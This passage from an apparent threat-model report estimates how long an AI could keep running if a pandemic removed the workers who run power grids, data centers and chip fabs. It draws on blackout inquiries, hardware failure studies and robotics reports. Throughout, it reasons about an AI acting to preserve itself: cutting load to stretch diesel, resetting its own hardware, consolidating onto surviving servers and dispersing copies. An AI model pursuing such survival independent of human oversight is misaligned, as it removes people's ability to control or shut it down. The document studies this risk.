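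One reason to expect people to return to work even in a very bad pandemic is that they need food, water and electricity themselves. Operators who understood that the grid would fail without them might take risks they would not take for a salary. This could keep the grid running, at least for a while, and some of that power might still reach the AI.

### Would essential workers take the risk?

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thinks fear of infection could cause essential services to collapse. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he considers a pandemic with 90% lethality and asks how food, water, power, law enforcement and healthcare could continue. He proposes giving essential workers enough protection that they are willing to do their jobs.

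Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues describe how such a collapse might happen. Most people can stay at home only if workers keep supplying food, water, power and police protection. If too many of these workers die, fall ill or refuse to come in, some households run out of what they need. People then leave home to look for supplies, spreading the disease. This kills or frightens away more workers and interrupts more services, and society collapses as law and order break down.

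In this argument, workers' beliefs about their risk can matter as much as the risk itself. Gopal and colleagues point out that people might refuse to work even while cases are falling, if they think they could catch a deadly disease and carry it home. A few widely shared stories of workers who had fatally infected their families could be enough to make others refuse.

The mechanism is plausible, but Gopal and colleagues are more certain about where it leads than their evidence allows. They write that societies "will collapse" if too many essential workers are missing, but they don't give a threshold. They also list as an open question how a disease's fatality rate affects people's willingness to work. This is the same gap as before, the value of *h* when *f* is high, and the whole argument depends on it. A government could also slow the spiral at several points, for example by rationing supplies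 or having soldiers do police work, which Gopal and colleagues recommend.

The spiral matters in the version of the scenario where maintenance crews are lost, because it could outlast the disease. Absenteeism could keep rising after infections peak if frightened workers stay away and the services that let everyone else stay at home begin to fail.

### Protecting the workers

Esvelt estimates that the workers to protect make up just over 10% of the US population. Producing food and water employs 2.7%, warehousing and distribution 1.2%, energy 0.4%, and the police and national guard 0.3%, for a subtotal of 4.6%. Healthcare adds 5% and critical manufacturing 0.6%. Official lists of essential workers cover 16.5% of the population, but they include jobs in finance that people can often do from home.

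Gopal and colleagues divide these workers by how soon their absence would harm society. "Primary essential" workers provide food, water, power and law enforcement, or make protective equipment. "Secondary essential" workers repair machines and make parts, and society can do without them for weeks to months, until stocks run down and machines break. Gopal and colleagues rank healthcare workers last for scarce protective equipment, because most people would survive without hospitals but not without food or water.

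Ordinary masks would not be good enough. An N95 mask is meant to block 95% of small particles, but Gopal and colleagues cite tests in which it blocked 79–90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57–86% when worn loosely. Tighter rubber respirators need individual fitting, which is impractical for millions of people. Tightly sealed masks also gave more than 90% of long-term wearers headaches or skin reactions.

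Esvelt and his co-authors want what they call pandemic-proof personal protective equipment, or P4E. Most designs would pump clean air into a space around the wearer's face so that germs couldn't leak in. Gopal and colleagues want it to remove more than 99.97% of infectious particles, fit nearly everyone without training, be comfortable enough to wear all day for months, keep the wearer's face visible, and cost about $200. At that price, sets for 4.6% of the US population would cost roughly $3 billion. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet developed affordable equipment of this kind, but that it probably needed no fundamental advances.

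The effect on staffing could be large. Suppose protective equipment cut the attack rate among essential workers from 60% to 6% and made them confident enough that absenteeism fell from 40% to 15%. With the same fatality ratio of 50%, 3% would die and about 82% would be at work, instead of 42%. The crew of ten would then have at least the six people it needs more than 97% of the time. These numbers are also invented, and the result depends on workers avoiding infection at home too, where they would presumably take the equipment off.

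Equipment would have to reach people within days, so Gopal and colleagues want governments to keep current lists of essential workers and their addresses, store equipment nearby, and arrange delivery in advance. They also suggest having people work apart. Workers who never share a room with others, or enter one that someone else has left in the past four to six hours, shouldn't need equipment. Many people who repair power and communications cables already work this way, and more automation would let others do so.

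Some of the AI's own maintenance staff could work alone too, since one technician can replace a server without anyone else in the room. If protective equipment were scarce, data-center technicians might have to wait for it unless their government counted them as part of the communications network. Power station crews would be among the first to get it, and protecting them would also help keep the AI's electricity on.

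## How long would power grids run without people?

If a pandemic killed many of the people who run power stations, how long an AI continued to get electricity from the grid would depend heavily on how suddenly the workers were lost. If everyone vanished at once, most of a large grid would probably lose power within days. A workforce that shrank over several weeks would have time to prepare, and might keep part of the grid running for a year or more.

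### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce as much as customers are using at every moment. Engineers judge the balance by the frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. It should be 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the spinning generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls; it rises when customers draw less.

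Automatic controls correct small errors in frequency. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official American inquiry into that winter's blackouts, describes the process. Within seconds, devices called governors raise the output of each generator with spare capacity. A generator producing 475 megawatts (MW) out of a maximum of 500 can add 25. A central system then adjusts several power stations to bring the frequency back to normal. Once spare capacity runs low, operators have to start other stations or ask large customers to use less. As a last resort they disconnect customers, which engineers call load shedding.

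If the frequency falls too fast for operators to respond, automatic switches called relays disconnect customers. In Texas, they disconnect the first 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz. Other relays disconnect generators, because running at the wrong speed can damage them. If many generators disconnect together, they can bring down the whole grid.

Voltage also needs balancing, and it varies from place to place. Lightly loaded lines tend to raise it. Operators can hold it down with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power (power that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work).

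If people disappeared, electricity demand would probably fall well below normal within hours, because nobody would cook dinner or start a shift. It wouldn't reach zero, since lights, refrigerators and heaters would stay on, and some factory machines would run until they jammed or ran out of material. Lower demand would save fuel, but it wouldn't necessarily make the grid easier to run. Controls can turn generators down to match demand, but many plants can't run below a certain output, and operators normally decide which ones to switch off. Voltage would also rise on lightly loaded lines, as New York's operators found in 2020.

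### Fifteen minutes in Texas

The Texas grid came close to a total blackout on February 15, 2021, even though operators were on duty throughout. The grid, which ERCOT runs, has only small links to its neighbors. Freezing equipment and a gas shortage were shutting down generators faster than operators could make up for the lost output. By 1:18 a.m., there was so little spare output that losing one unit producing 133 MW, about 0.2% of demand, lowered the frequency by 0.03 Hz.

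| Time (a.m.) | Frequency (Hz) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 | Operators order the first 1,000 MW of load shedding |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | They order another 1,000 MW |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | They order another 3,000 MW |
| 1:51 | below 59.4 | A nine-minute timer starts on generator relays |
| 1:54 | 59.304 | The frequency reaches its lowest point |
| 1:55 | 59.306, rising to 59.401 | Operators order another 3,500 MW, and the frequency climbs back above 59.4 |
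| 2:00 | still rising | They order another 2,000 MW, for a total of 10,500 MW |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of everything then running. FERC and NERC thought this could have blacked out all of ERCOT.

With nobody in the control room, the frequency would almost certainly have reached 59.3 Hz, and the relays would have started disconnecting customers. This might have saved the grid, but sudden automatic cuts can also make voltage or frequency overshoot, which can disconnect more generators. FERC and NERC concluded that only a detailed simulation could show how far a blackout would have spread. During the actual recovery, the frequency rose so quickly that one coal unit producing 933 MW couldn't release the energy in its boiler fast enough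 and shut down.

ERCOT's operators did all of this by giving instructions to other companies, without touching any equipment themselves. An AI with access to the right control systems might be able to do that part. But it couldn't thaw a frozen pipe or repair a gas well, and the emergency lasted days because so much equipment needed that kind of work.

Load shedding also made the fuel shortage worse. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed had no protection from power cuts, so some of the cuts that saved the grid also reduced the supply of gas to power stations. Nobody knows how large this effect was, because the cold was also shutting down gas sites. ERCOT's load shedding lasted almost three days and peaked at 20,000 MW.

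### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 happened too fast for anyone to intervene. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, calls it the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate it.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), 355 MW of wind and solar generation in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed within a second by 928 MW across five provinces. The rising voltage disconnected more generators, which raised it further. Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had all disconnected by 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss in Granada.

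Those three losses came to about 2,010 MW. Digital Substation reports that Spain then lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 MW. WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*, a summary of the Spanish government's inquiry, puts the final collapse to zero voltage between 12:33:18 and 12:33:30. Automatic load shedding worked as intended but couldn't stop the collapse, because the voltage was too high and disconnecting customers tends to raise it further.

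People's actions before those 24 seconds, and the actions they had no time to take, mattered more. Spain's operators switched its shunt reactors manually. They had disconnected some earlier, when voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. They had no time to reconnect the rest. Most Spanish renewable plants also didn't adjust to changes in voltage. The American research institute EPRI (2025) noted that Spain had for many years required them to be able to do this but hadn't used the ability.

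If the Spanish grid had been unattended, nobody would have switched the reactors at all, and a steep fall in demand would also have raised the voltage. The Spanish blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, so it suggests that an unattended grid could fail this way but is weaker evidence that most would.

### When nobody corrects a fault

Operators try to run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any single large piece of equipment. After each loss they have to rearrange the flow of power, or the grid might not survive the next one.

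The storm that hit Texas provided another example further north and east. At 6:00 a.m. on February 16, MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, declared an emergency because of what could happen if a particular 345,000-volt line failed. The line failed ten minutes later. MISO cut the power it was passing to its neighbor, SPP, by about 4,300 MW, and SPP disconnected 2,718 MW of its own customers' demand, which it had restored by 10:07.

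Without those decisions, the remaining lines might have stayed overloaded until their relays disconnected them. The power would then have shifted to other lines and overloaded some of those too, in what engineers call a cascade.

How soon a cascade would start on an unattended grid is partly a matter of luck. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a region has one serious fault every two days on average, at random times, and can survive one uncorrected fault but not two. The chance that it fails within *t* days is then

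1 − (1 + *t*/2) × *e*^(−*t*/2)

This gives 9% for the first day, 26% for the first two days and 86% for the first week. The real figures would probably be worse, because power stations would also shut down for lack of staff.

### What each kind of power station needs

The most detailed estimate of how long power stations would run unattended comes from the Straight Dope, a newspaper-style question-and-answer column, in reply to a reader's question about a zombie apocalypse. Una, who wrote the reply, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, drew on many months spent in power station control rooms and consulted others in the industry.

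| Type of plant | With nobody there | With a crew but no fuel deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12–18 hours | 45–60 days, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Gas | One to three days | Until the pipeline loses pressure |
| Nuclear | Perhaps a few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more |
| Hydro | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

Coal plants need the most attention. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers inside the plant. Full bunkers hold enough coal for between eight hours and a little over a day, but a plant may start losing output after two to four hours if the coal doesn't reach all the burners evenly. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average.

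Gas turbines are simpler machines. Una once worked at a plant where they ran almost unattended for three days at a time, with operators only turning the output down at night and up in the morning. Combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's hot exhaust to make steam and generate more power, would probably last only a day or two. Most gas plants keep little or no fuel on site, so they also need a working pipeline. Pipelines need electricity for their controls and some other equipment, so a power failure in one place could cut off gas to distant plants.

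A nuclear plant can go 500 days or more between refuelings, but the two operators Una asked expected it to run unattended for a week at most. It would probably stop sooner if the surrounding grid failed. Its fuel would keep producing heat after shutdown, so the plant would need emergency generators to run the cooling pumps.

Hydroelectric plants would run longest because they have few controls and a reservoir can hold weeks or months of water. Wind and solar farms need no fuel, and many already run with nobody on site. But most rely on the rest of the grid to set the frequency and voltage, and they switch off when it fails. An off-grid solar installation that supplied only an AI's own computers would avoid this problem.

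Una wrote the column about 20 years ago, when coal provided 51% of electricity in the United States. Coal's share has since fallen a long way, and gas is now the largest source. The first wave of shutdowns might therefore come later than Una expected, but more of the grid would depend on gas pipelines.

### Starting again from nothing

Most power stations can't restart on their own after a total blackout, because they need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls. A black start means restarting a grid without outside power. It begins with a few plants that can start by themselves, often dams or small gas turbines. Operators use them to power a line to a larger plant, start that plant, and then reconnect customers a few at a time. This creates a small working grid, called an island. Crews build several islands in different places, match their frequencies and join them.

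Reconnecting customers too quickly can shut an island down again. After a long blackout, heaters, refrigerators and motors all start at once, so a neighborhood can draw much more power than its normal peak. Operators and field crews therefore have to coordinate work across power stations, substations and control rooms that may be hundreds of miles apart.

They might also have to do it without telephones. *The consequences of large scale blackouts* predicts that landlines would fail immediately or within a few hours, and mobile networks soon afterwards as their base stations lose power. Internal government networks might last a few days. Grid companies have their own communications, but those need backup power too.

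After their blackout, Spain and Portugal had everyone at work and neighbors with power. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* reports that hydro plants and the links to France and Morocco helped the recovery. Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first black-start attempts still failed and certain lines kept disconnecting. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00. The Spanish inquiry counts supply as fully restored at 14:36 that afternoon.

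Texas wouldn't have had much help from outside. ERCOT had 28 units that could perform a black start, all of which used gas as their main fuel. At about 1:45 a.m. on February 15, when the danger was greatest, six of them were out of action or could produce less than usual. At some point during the storm, 82% of the 28 units broke down, lost output or failed to start.

A pandemic could affect many black-start sites (plants that can start without power from the grid) at once, so keeping a grid running with a reduced workforce looks much easier than restarting it. If the grid collapsed while most of the staff were sick or hiding, it might stay dark until enough of them came back, even if little equipment had broken.

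### If everyone vanished at once

Una estimated that if nobody were left to run the North American grid, scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours. Much of the grid would be unstable within 12 hours, and most of the United States and Canada would be without power within 24, except for a few rural areas near dams. By the end of a week, only a few abandoned sites would still have power. Una called this a guess, but it seems to be the only published estimate by someone with experience running power plants.

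The other estimates are weaker. In an online thread about AI takeover, one participant claimed that grids would collapse "within days" and that an AI would have no power after two weeks at most. The participant's evidence was two Reddit comments, one of them from a forum about surviving zombies. These comments add almost no evidence, though the claim may well be right, since it roughly agrees with Una's estimate.

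In a television documentary, according to viewers' accounts, most lights also go out after a couple of days, while Hoover Dam keeps generating for a year or two, until something clogs its water intakes. People who worked at the dam apparently told the program that it could run unattended for a very long time. Their opinion covers only the dam itself, and the lines that carry its power to Las Vegas could fail much sooner.

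The official investigations into the blackouts in Texas and Spain are far more reliable than any of this. They show how quickly a grid can fail once it runs short of spare output or loses control of its voltage, and how little time people have to act, but they don't cover how long an unattended grid would last. Nobody seems to have published a simulation of a national grid with no staff.

Most of a large grid would probably run for between half a day and a week without people, most likely one to three days. The range is wide because coal plants, pipelines and reactors would fail at different times, and a storm or an unlucky fault could black out the whole grid early. A grid that runs almost entirely on hydro, like Quebec's, might last longer. Half a day could also be too pessimistic if the grid split into islands where supply happened to match demand, but this is hard to count on. During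 the North American blackout of August 2003, an island in western New York kept nearly 6,000 MW in service, and operators later used it to help restart the rest of the grid. Una thinks the island wouldn't have formed without people working to isolate it.

No disease would remove every worker within the same hour, so these times are close to a worst case for the AI.

### If the staff dwindled over weeks

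In a real pandemic, operators would see the staff shortage coming. They could cut power to whole districts, split the grid into islands so that a failure in one wouldn't spread to the others, and keep their best-staffed plants running. Una adds that they could turn off less important alarms that might shut a plant down, and ignore some safety and emissions rules. If they were going to lose a nuclear plant's crew, they could shut the reactor down while the grid could still power its cooling.

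Splitting the grid into small islands protects each island from its neighbors' failures but makes it more vulnerable to its own. FERC and NERC point out that losing a generator makes the frequency fall more steeply in ERCOT than in the larger American grids, because ERCOT is smaller.

Some control room work can move elsewhere. NERC found that during COVID-19, some companies had people at home do tasks that didn't require a licensed operator, so fewer people had to share the control room. PJM, the largest electricity market in North America, tried to prepare more people to fill in, according to IEEE-USA InSight's *PES Report Ensuring Service Continuity During the Pandemic*. The US Department of Homeland Security advised companies to consider a "reserve force" in case they couldn't meet minimum staffing, according to E&E News' *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators brace for the worst*. These measures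 would help most in the early weeks, before small crews fell below minimum staffing.

Fuel would become the bigger problem over time. Lower demand would help, since a 50-day coal stockpile would last about 100 days at a plant running at half its usual output. A few coal plants sit next to their own mines and could run for years if enough miners and operators survived. Nuclear plants would eventually need refueling, which takes many specialists. Gas plants would be most at risk because they depend on people continuously maintaining wells and pipelines.

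A grid that lost half or more of its staff to the pandemic could plausibly run for anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year. It might last only weeks in a region that relies on gas and loses its pipeline crews, and more than a year in one with plenty of hydro or nuclear power whose operators shrink the grid early. Which workers died would matter nearly as much as how many did. If enough workers survived and came back, the grid might never fail completely.

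The AI could still lose power before the grid failed. In Texas, operators tried to spare hospitals and police stations from the power cuts, which left fewer customers to disconnect. In a long shortage, large data centers would be an obvious choice to disconnect, because cutting off a few of them could save 1,000 MW with a handful of switches, and many have their own generators. Operators might keep some connected because hospitals, phone networks or the grid itself needed their computers. An AI running in one of those data centers would be much less likely to lose power than one running elsewhere.

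## How long would data centers run without people?

Backup systems can keep most data centers running through a power cut of a day or two, assuming fuel trucks arrive before the tanks are empty. If no trucks came, a site that kept all its servers on would probably lose power about two days after losing the grid. A site that switched off nearly everything might run on the same fuel for months. If the power never failed, many chips would still work years later, so a broken pump or network would be more likely to stop the AI than a shortage of chips.

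### From the power cut to the last of the diesel

When the grid fails, batteries take over immediately and must last until the backup generators start, which typically takes 10–30 seconds, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical. Older designs had 15–30 minutes of battery because generators don't always start. *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center* finds that none of the main industry standards sets a fixed minimum, so a site can have much less. The extra minutes mostly give staff time to fix a generator that fails to start, so they would be of little use at an empty site.

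Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reports that most operators use diesel for their backup generators. The institute's two highest data center ratings, Tier III and Tier IV, require generators with no limit on consecutive running hours, according to Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013). At sites with these ratings, the fuel would usually run out before the engines failed.

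Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* puts the usual on-site supply of diesel at about 48 hours. The tank under each generator typically holds enough for 12–24 hours, according to Enchanted Rock's *The Diesel Dilemma Series*, and larger tanks elsewhere hold the rest. Enchanted Rock sells gas generators, so it has a reason to make diesel look bad, but 48 hours is plausible.

The company calculates that a 500-megawatt (MW) data center would burn about 36,400 gallons of diesel an hour, or nearly 874,000 gallons a day. Delivering that much would take close to 100 tanker trucks a day, at about 9,000 gallons each. In a pandemic that kept most drivers at home, hospitals and water utilities would want the same diesel.

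But the 48 hours assume that the site is running at full load. Two days of diesel for 500 MW could generate 24,000 megawatt hours. If the AI, or the last people to leave, switched off everything except 1 MW of servers and cooling, the same fuel would in theory last 24,000 hours, or about two years and nine months. In practice it would last less time, because big engines waste fuel at light loads and stored diesel slowly goes bad. The fuel would also be in many separate tanks. A site could use all of them by running its generators one after another, which would also spread the wear, but only if its controls allowed it and the engines started. Even a tenth of the theoretical time would be more than three months.

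### Cooling, water and network links

A data center that has power can still overheat. Suppose a rack draws 100 kilowatts and is cooled by 100 kilograms of water. If the water can't release its heat to the outside air, it warms by about 14°C a minute. Chips slow down and then switch off when they get too hot, so the hardware would probably survive, but the AI would stop running on it within minutes.

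Cooling rarely fails at a well-run site. Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified in a 32,000-GPU training job at Meta, two came from system cooling. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that facility and environmental faults made up 13% of fault tickets at a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, compared with 41% for hardware and 46% for software. But both companies had maintenance crews, and neither figure measures how long the pumps would have lasted without them.

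Many large sites cool themselves partly by evaporating water, which they get from a utility whose pumps also need electricity. Once the supply stopped and any stored water ran out, such a site would have to cut its load or shut down. Sites that circulate the same liquid in a closed loop need much less water, but a leak could still stop them. Running only a few servers would also help, because a building equipped to remove 500 MW of heat can easily remove 1 MW.

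The network inside a data center is fairly durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switch failed each month, and 0.051% of those switches had critical errors or crashed. At those rates, about 3% of the links and 3% of the switches would be out of action after five years without repairs. Some of the crashed switches might need only a restart.

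Links to the outside world would probably fail much sooner. Long-distance fiber cables need powered amplifiers roughly every 80 to 100 kilometers, and even an undamaged cable would stop carrying data once the batteries and generators at the amplifier stations ran out. An AI could keep running inside a single data center without these links, but copies in different places would lose contact with each other and with any people or robots elsewhere that they had been directing.

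### Sites with their own turbines

Some newer AI data centers generate their own power. xAI ran its first large site, in Memphis, partly on gas turbines. Hyperscale Data, a smaller American company, plans 40 MW of gas generation at a Michigan site that it wants to expand from 30 MW to 340 MW, according to ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД*. Cummins' *Evolution of Data Center Onsite Power Use* (2024) describes a shift from diesel generators that run for limited hours to on-site power that runs for much longer.

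A data center with gas generators could survive the loss of the grid, but the generators would stop if the pipeline stopped delivering gas, as *Diesel vs Gas Generator* points out. Many pipeline compressors burn gas from the line, which could keep the gas moving through a local blackout. The wells and processing plants would still need crews, and they can also lose power, as happened in Texas in 2021.

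The turbines also need people to change filters and oil, inspect the hot parts for cracks, and order replacements from a few manufacturers whose products were already scarce before any pandemic. The gas turbines that Una described ran almost unattended for three days at a time, far less than a year.

On a private power system, an AI could match supply and demand more easily than a grid operator can, because it would be the main user of the electricity. If a turbine failed, the AI could stop some of its own work within about a second, provided that it controlled the servers and the failure didn't shut everything down first. A site with many small turbines could therefore keep running as they failed one at a time. Nobody seems to have tested how long such a site would run without staff. A few days to a few weeks at high output seems plausible, and perhaps months at very low output if the gas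 kept flowing.

### How fast hardware fails if the power stays on

Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs in 2024. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, faults in the GPUs' memory another 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, converts these figures into a yearly failure rate of about 9%, based on 220 GPU and memory faults in 54 days, or 1.3% of the chips. But some of those 220 chips probably worked again after a reset, so 9% is likely too high for permanent failures in a new cluster, though it might be about right for an older one.

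A restart can fix many failures, though the share varies widely from one cluster to another. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, followed 918 of Nvidia's GPUs for 18 weeks while they ran models for users. The software had to restart 5,762 times. The GPU was intact in at least 4,443 of those cases, and its condition was unclear in the other 1,319. Only three recorded episodes required a GPU reset. The study counts only restarts on the same machines, so it is a poor guide to how many chips died.

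A running AI relies on something to restart it when it fails. The cluster held about 150 copies of various models and averaged 46 restarts a day, so a typical copy failed about every three days. Without restarts, most would have been down within a week. Software can do this work, though, and the median recovery took three and a half minutes.

Software has also become good at finding broken machines. On the platform described in *SIGMA*, which has roughly 2,000 accelerators, the share of hardware failures that the system handled without human help rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July. Salpekar and colleagues tested a diagnostic tool by planting about 1,500 failures in training jobs, and it identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. These systems keep jobs running by moving work from faulty machines to spares, which would eventually run out if no one repaired the faulty machines.

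It is hard to tell how quickly machines would become unusable from the number that operators take out of service. *From Detection to Recovery* notes that some of the machines removed have confirmed defects, while others are only slow or suspected of a fault. An AI with no replacements could keep using many of them.

Shared equipment may be a bigger danger. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. The system's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, but all of it went down eight times, or about once every 107 days. Networks caused three of these outages, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply one, while GPUs caused none. Engineers had to restart the system after such an outage, and an AI that ran only on that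 system couldn't have done it.

In the same study, one memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset. An AI could presumably monitor its own hardware more closely, and it could order many resets and reboots over the network.

### Two years on the seabed

The closest thing to a test of a data center without staff began in 2018, when Microsoft lowered a sealed container of servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands for 25 months and eight days. All About Industries reports that the container was filled with nitrogen and that nobody could reach the servers to repair them.

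Six of the 855 undersea servers failed, or 0.7%, according to TechRadar. In a comparison group on land, eight of 135 failed, or 5.9%. Microsoft's *Project Natick* gives the undersea failure rate as one-eighth of the rate on land. Few servers failed in either group, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports that the company attributed the lower rate mostly to the sea's steady temperature and the nitrogen around the servers, which doesn't corrode metal as damp air does.

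Electronics in a clean, cool, stable place can run for two years with nobody touching them. This result favors the AI, but Microsoft designed its underwater container to run unattended, and no one has designed a giant AI data center that way. The container also relied on power and a network connection from outside, where people were still working. CRN's *Microsoft's Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead* describes ordinary servers with an older kind of accelerator that ran much cooler than today's AI chips. Microsoft has since ended the project.

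### How long chips last

If a fraction *r* of the chips fails permanently each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)^*t*

With *r* at 9%, 0.91^5, or 62%, of the chips would still work after five years. The result depends heavily on the rate. The last two rows of the table below use the 2–5% a month that Li and colleagues cite from IBM. Many, but not all, of those failures needed a repair by the manufacturer, so these two rows are probably too pessimistic.

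| Where the rate comes from | Loss rate | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's undersea servers | 0.3% a year | over 99% | 98% | 97% |
| The comparison group on land | 2.9% a year | 97% | 86% | 75% |
| GPU and memory faults in the Llama 3 run | 9% a year | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| IBM, low end | 2% a month | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| IBM, high end | 5% a month | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |

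Estimates of chip life vary even more widely. Shilov quotes an unnamed Google architect who expected heavily used GPUs to last one to three years. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the quote to what looks like a paid interview, which gives an expert good reason to sound more certain than he is. Goedecke also lists evidence for longer lives. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full utilization, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

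Fortune (2026) also gives a figure of about three years for how long AI hardware remains worth its cost, but an AI trying to survive wouldn't need its chips to make a profit.

Better data comes from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran for nearly seven years. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analyzed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU use and found that reliability depended on how well the heat escaped. As Goedecke reads their results, over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the cabinets lasted three years. Between just over 60% and more than 90% of them lasted six years, depending on their position. But people reworked Titan's GPUs in three rounds, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards, and more GPUs would have failed without that work.

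AI Impacts estimated that GPUs last five to seven years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks they can last for decades, and adds that an AI unable to get new ones would keep them clean and cool. These estimates conflict less than they seem to. If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be dead after a little more than seven years, but 15% would still work after 20. AI Impacts' estimate is roughly right for a typical chip in hard use, though the longest-lasting chips may survive for decades, as Byrnes thinks.

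No data-center GPU has run for several decades yet, so Byrnes is extrapolating. The loss rate probably wouldn't stay constant for that long, because solder joints, fans and capacitors wear out. But Titan supports his point about cooling, and an AI with far more chips than it can power could leave most of them switched off as spares.

### Retreating to fewer machines

An AI could lose nearly all of its compute and still run. In the cluster that Saereesitthipitak and colleagues studied, one copy of a model typically used eight GPUs or fewer. Huawei used hundreds of chips to run DeepSeek V3 because it was serving many users at once. At one byte each, that model's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight B200 chips. The most capable models may be larger, but they probably don't need a whole data center.

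A cluster the size of Meta's has 16,384 chips in 2,048 servers. If 62% of the chips still work after five years and failures strike at random, about 2% of the servers (0.62 to the eighth power) will have all eight chips working. That leaves more than 40 complete servers, each of which could run a copy of the AI. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, they would draw about half a megawatt before cooling. The 500 MW site's diesel could supply that for a long time.

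However, a few dozen copies could do far less research and planning than many thousands, just when the AI needed to work out how to repair its power supply and eventually make new chips. The servers would also all be in one building, where a flood, a fire or a failed pump could stop every copy at once, no matter how many spare chips there were. Several small groups of servers in different places would be safer.

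The calculation also counts most of the working chips as lost, because they sit in servers with at least one failed chip. Software could use some of them, as Huawei's does. Moving working chips into working servers would take a technician or a robot.

### What robots do in data centers

By late 2026, robots were doing a small part of this physical work. Meta used machines to move heavy server racks and track inventory at several sites, and was testing others that could plug in network cables and press the power buttons on servers, according to Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* adds that robots at an Ohio site were reseating components, which means removing and reinserting a part to fix a bad connection.

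The robots were slower than human technicians and worked under supervision. The camera on Meta's inventory robot couldn't tell red indicator lights from green ones, tbreak reports, so people still had to do some checks. The headline of TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* mentions replacing up to 80% of the human workload. That figure comes from one Meta worker, who was describing what might happen in certain roles if the cable-swapping robot succeeded.

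In experiments by Microsoft researchers, one robot arm pushes tangled cables aside while a second inserts a transceiver, the small plug-in part that connects a cable to a switch. Hyperscale Data has so far only announced a plan to train 30 humanoid robots at its Michigan site.

These reports cover only work among the servers. None describes a robot that can fix a diesel engine, replace a coolant pump or find a leak. The failures that call for these repairs are the ones that would shut down a whole site. The robots would also break down and need repairs.

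Robots would have to replace few people, at least on site. AI data centers typically employ between 15 and 300 workers, according to an analysis cited in Information Age, although outside contractors do some of the repairs. If 42% of the workforce were still at work, as in the earlier example, a site with 15 employees would have about six. Six people with the right skills and a few robots might keep part of a data center running for years if they had power and parts. Without people, the robots of late 2026 could probably keep some servers running, but only until something broke outside the server hall.

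## When would chip production stop, and when would that matter to the AI?

Chip factories, or fabs, would probably stop before most data centers did, and restarting them could take from weeks to decades. An AI could still run for years without new chips, as long as it had power and cooling for the ones already installed.

### What a fab needs

A fab builds chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines called tools coat each wafer with a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch the pattern into the film and wash away the waste. They repeat these steps many times to build up the chip's layers. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the tools stand in cleanrooms, where fans push air through filters day and night. The tools also need steady electricity, extremely pure water, and a constant supply of gases and chemicals.

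The Dutch chipmaker NXP writes that if a fab loses power, gas or water for even a fraction of a second, its systems pause and staff have to recheck the equipment and the wafers. NXP's two fabs in Austin, Texas, lost most of these supplies during the winter storm of February 2021, when homes got priority over factories. A fab's tools also need the room temperature to stay within about one degree of its target.

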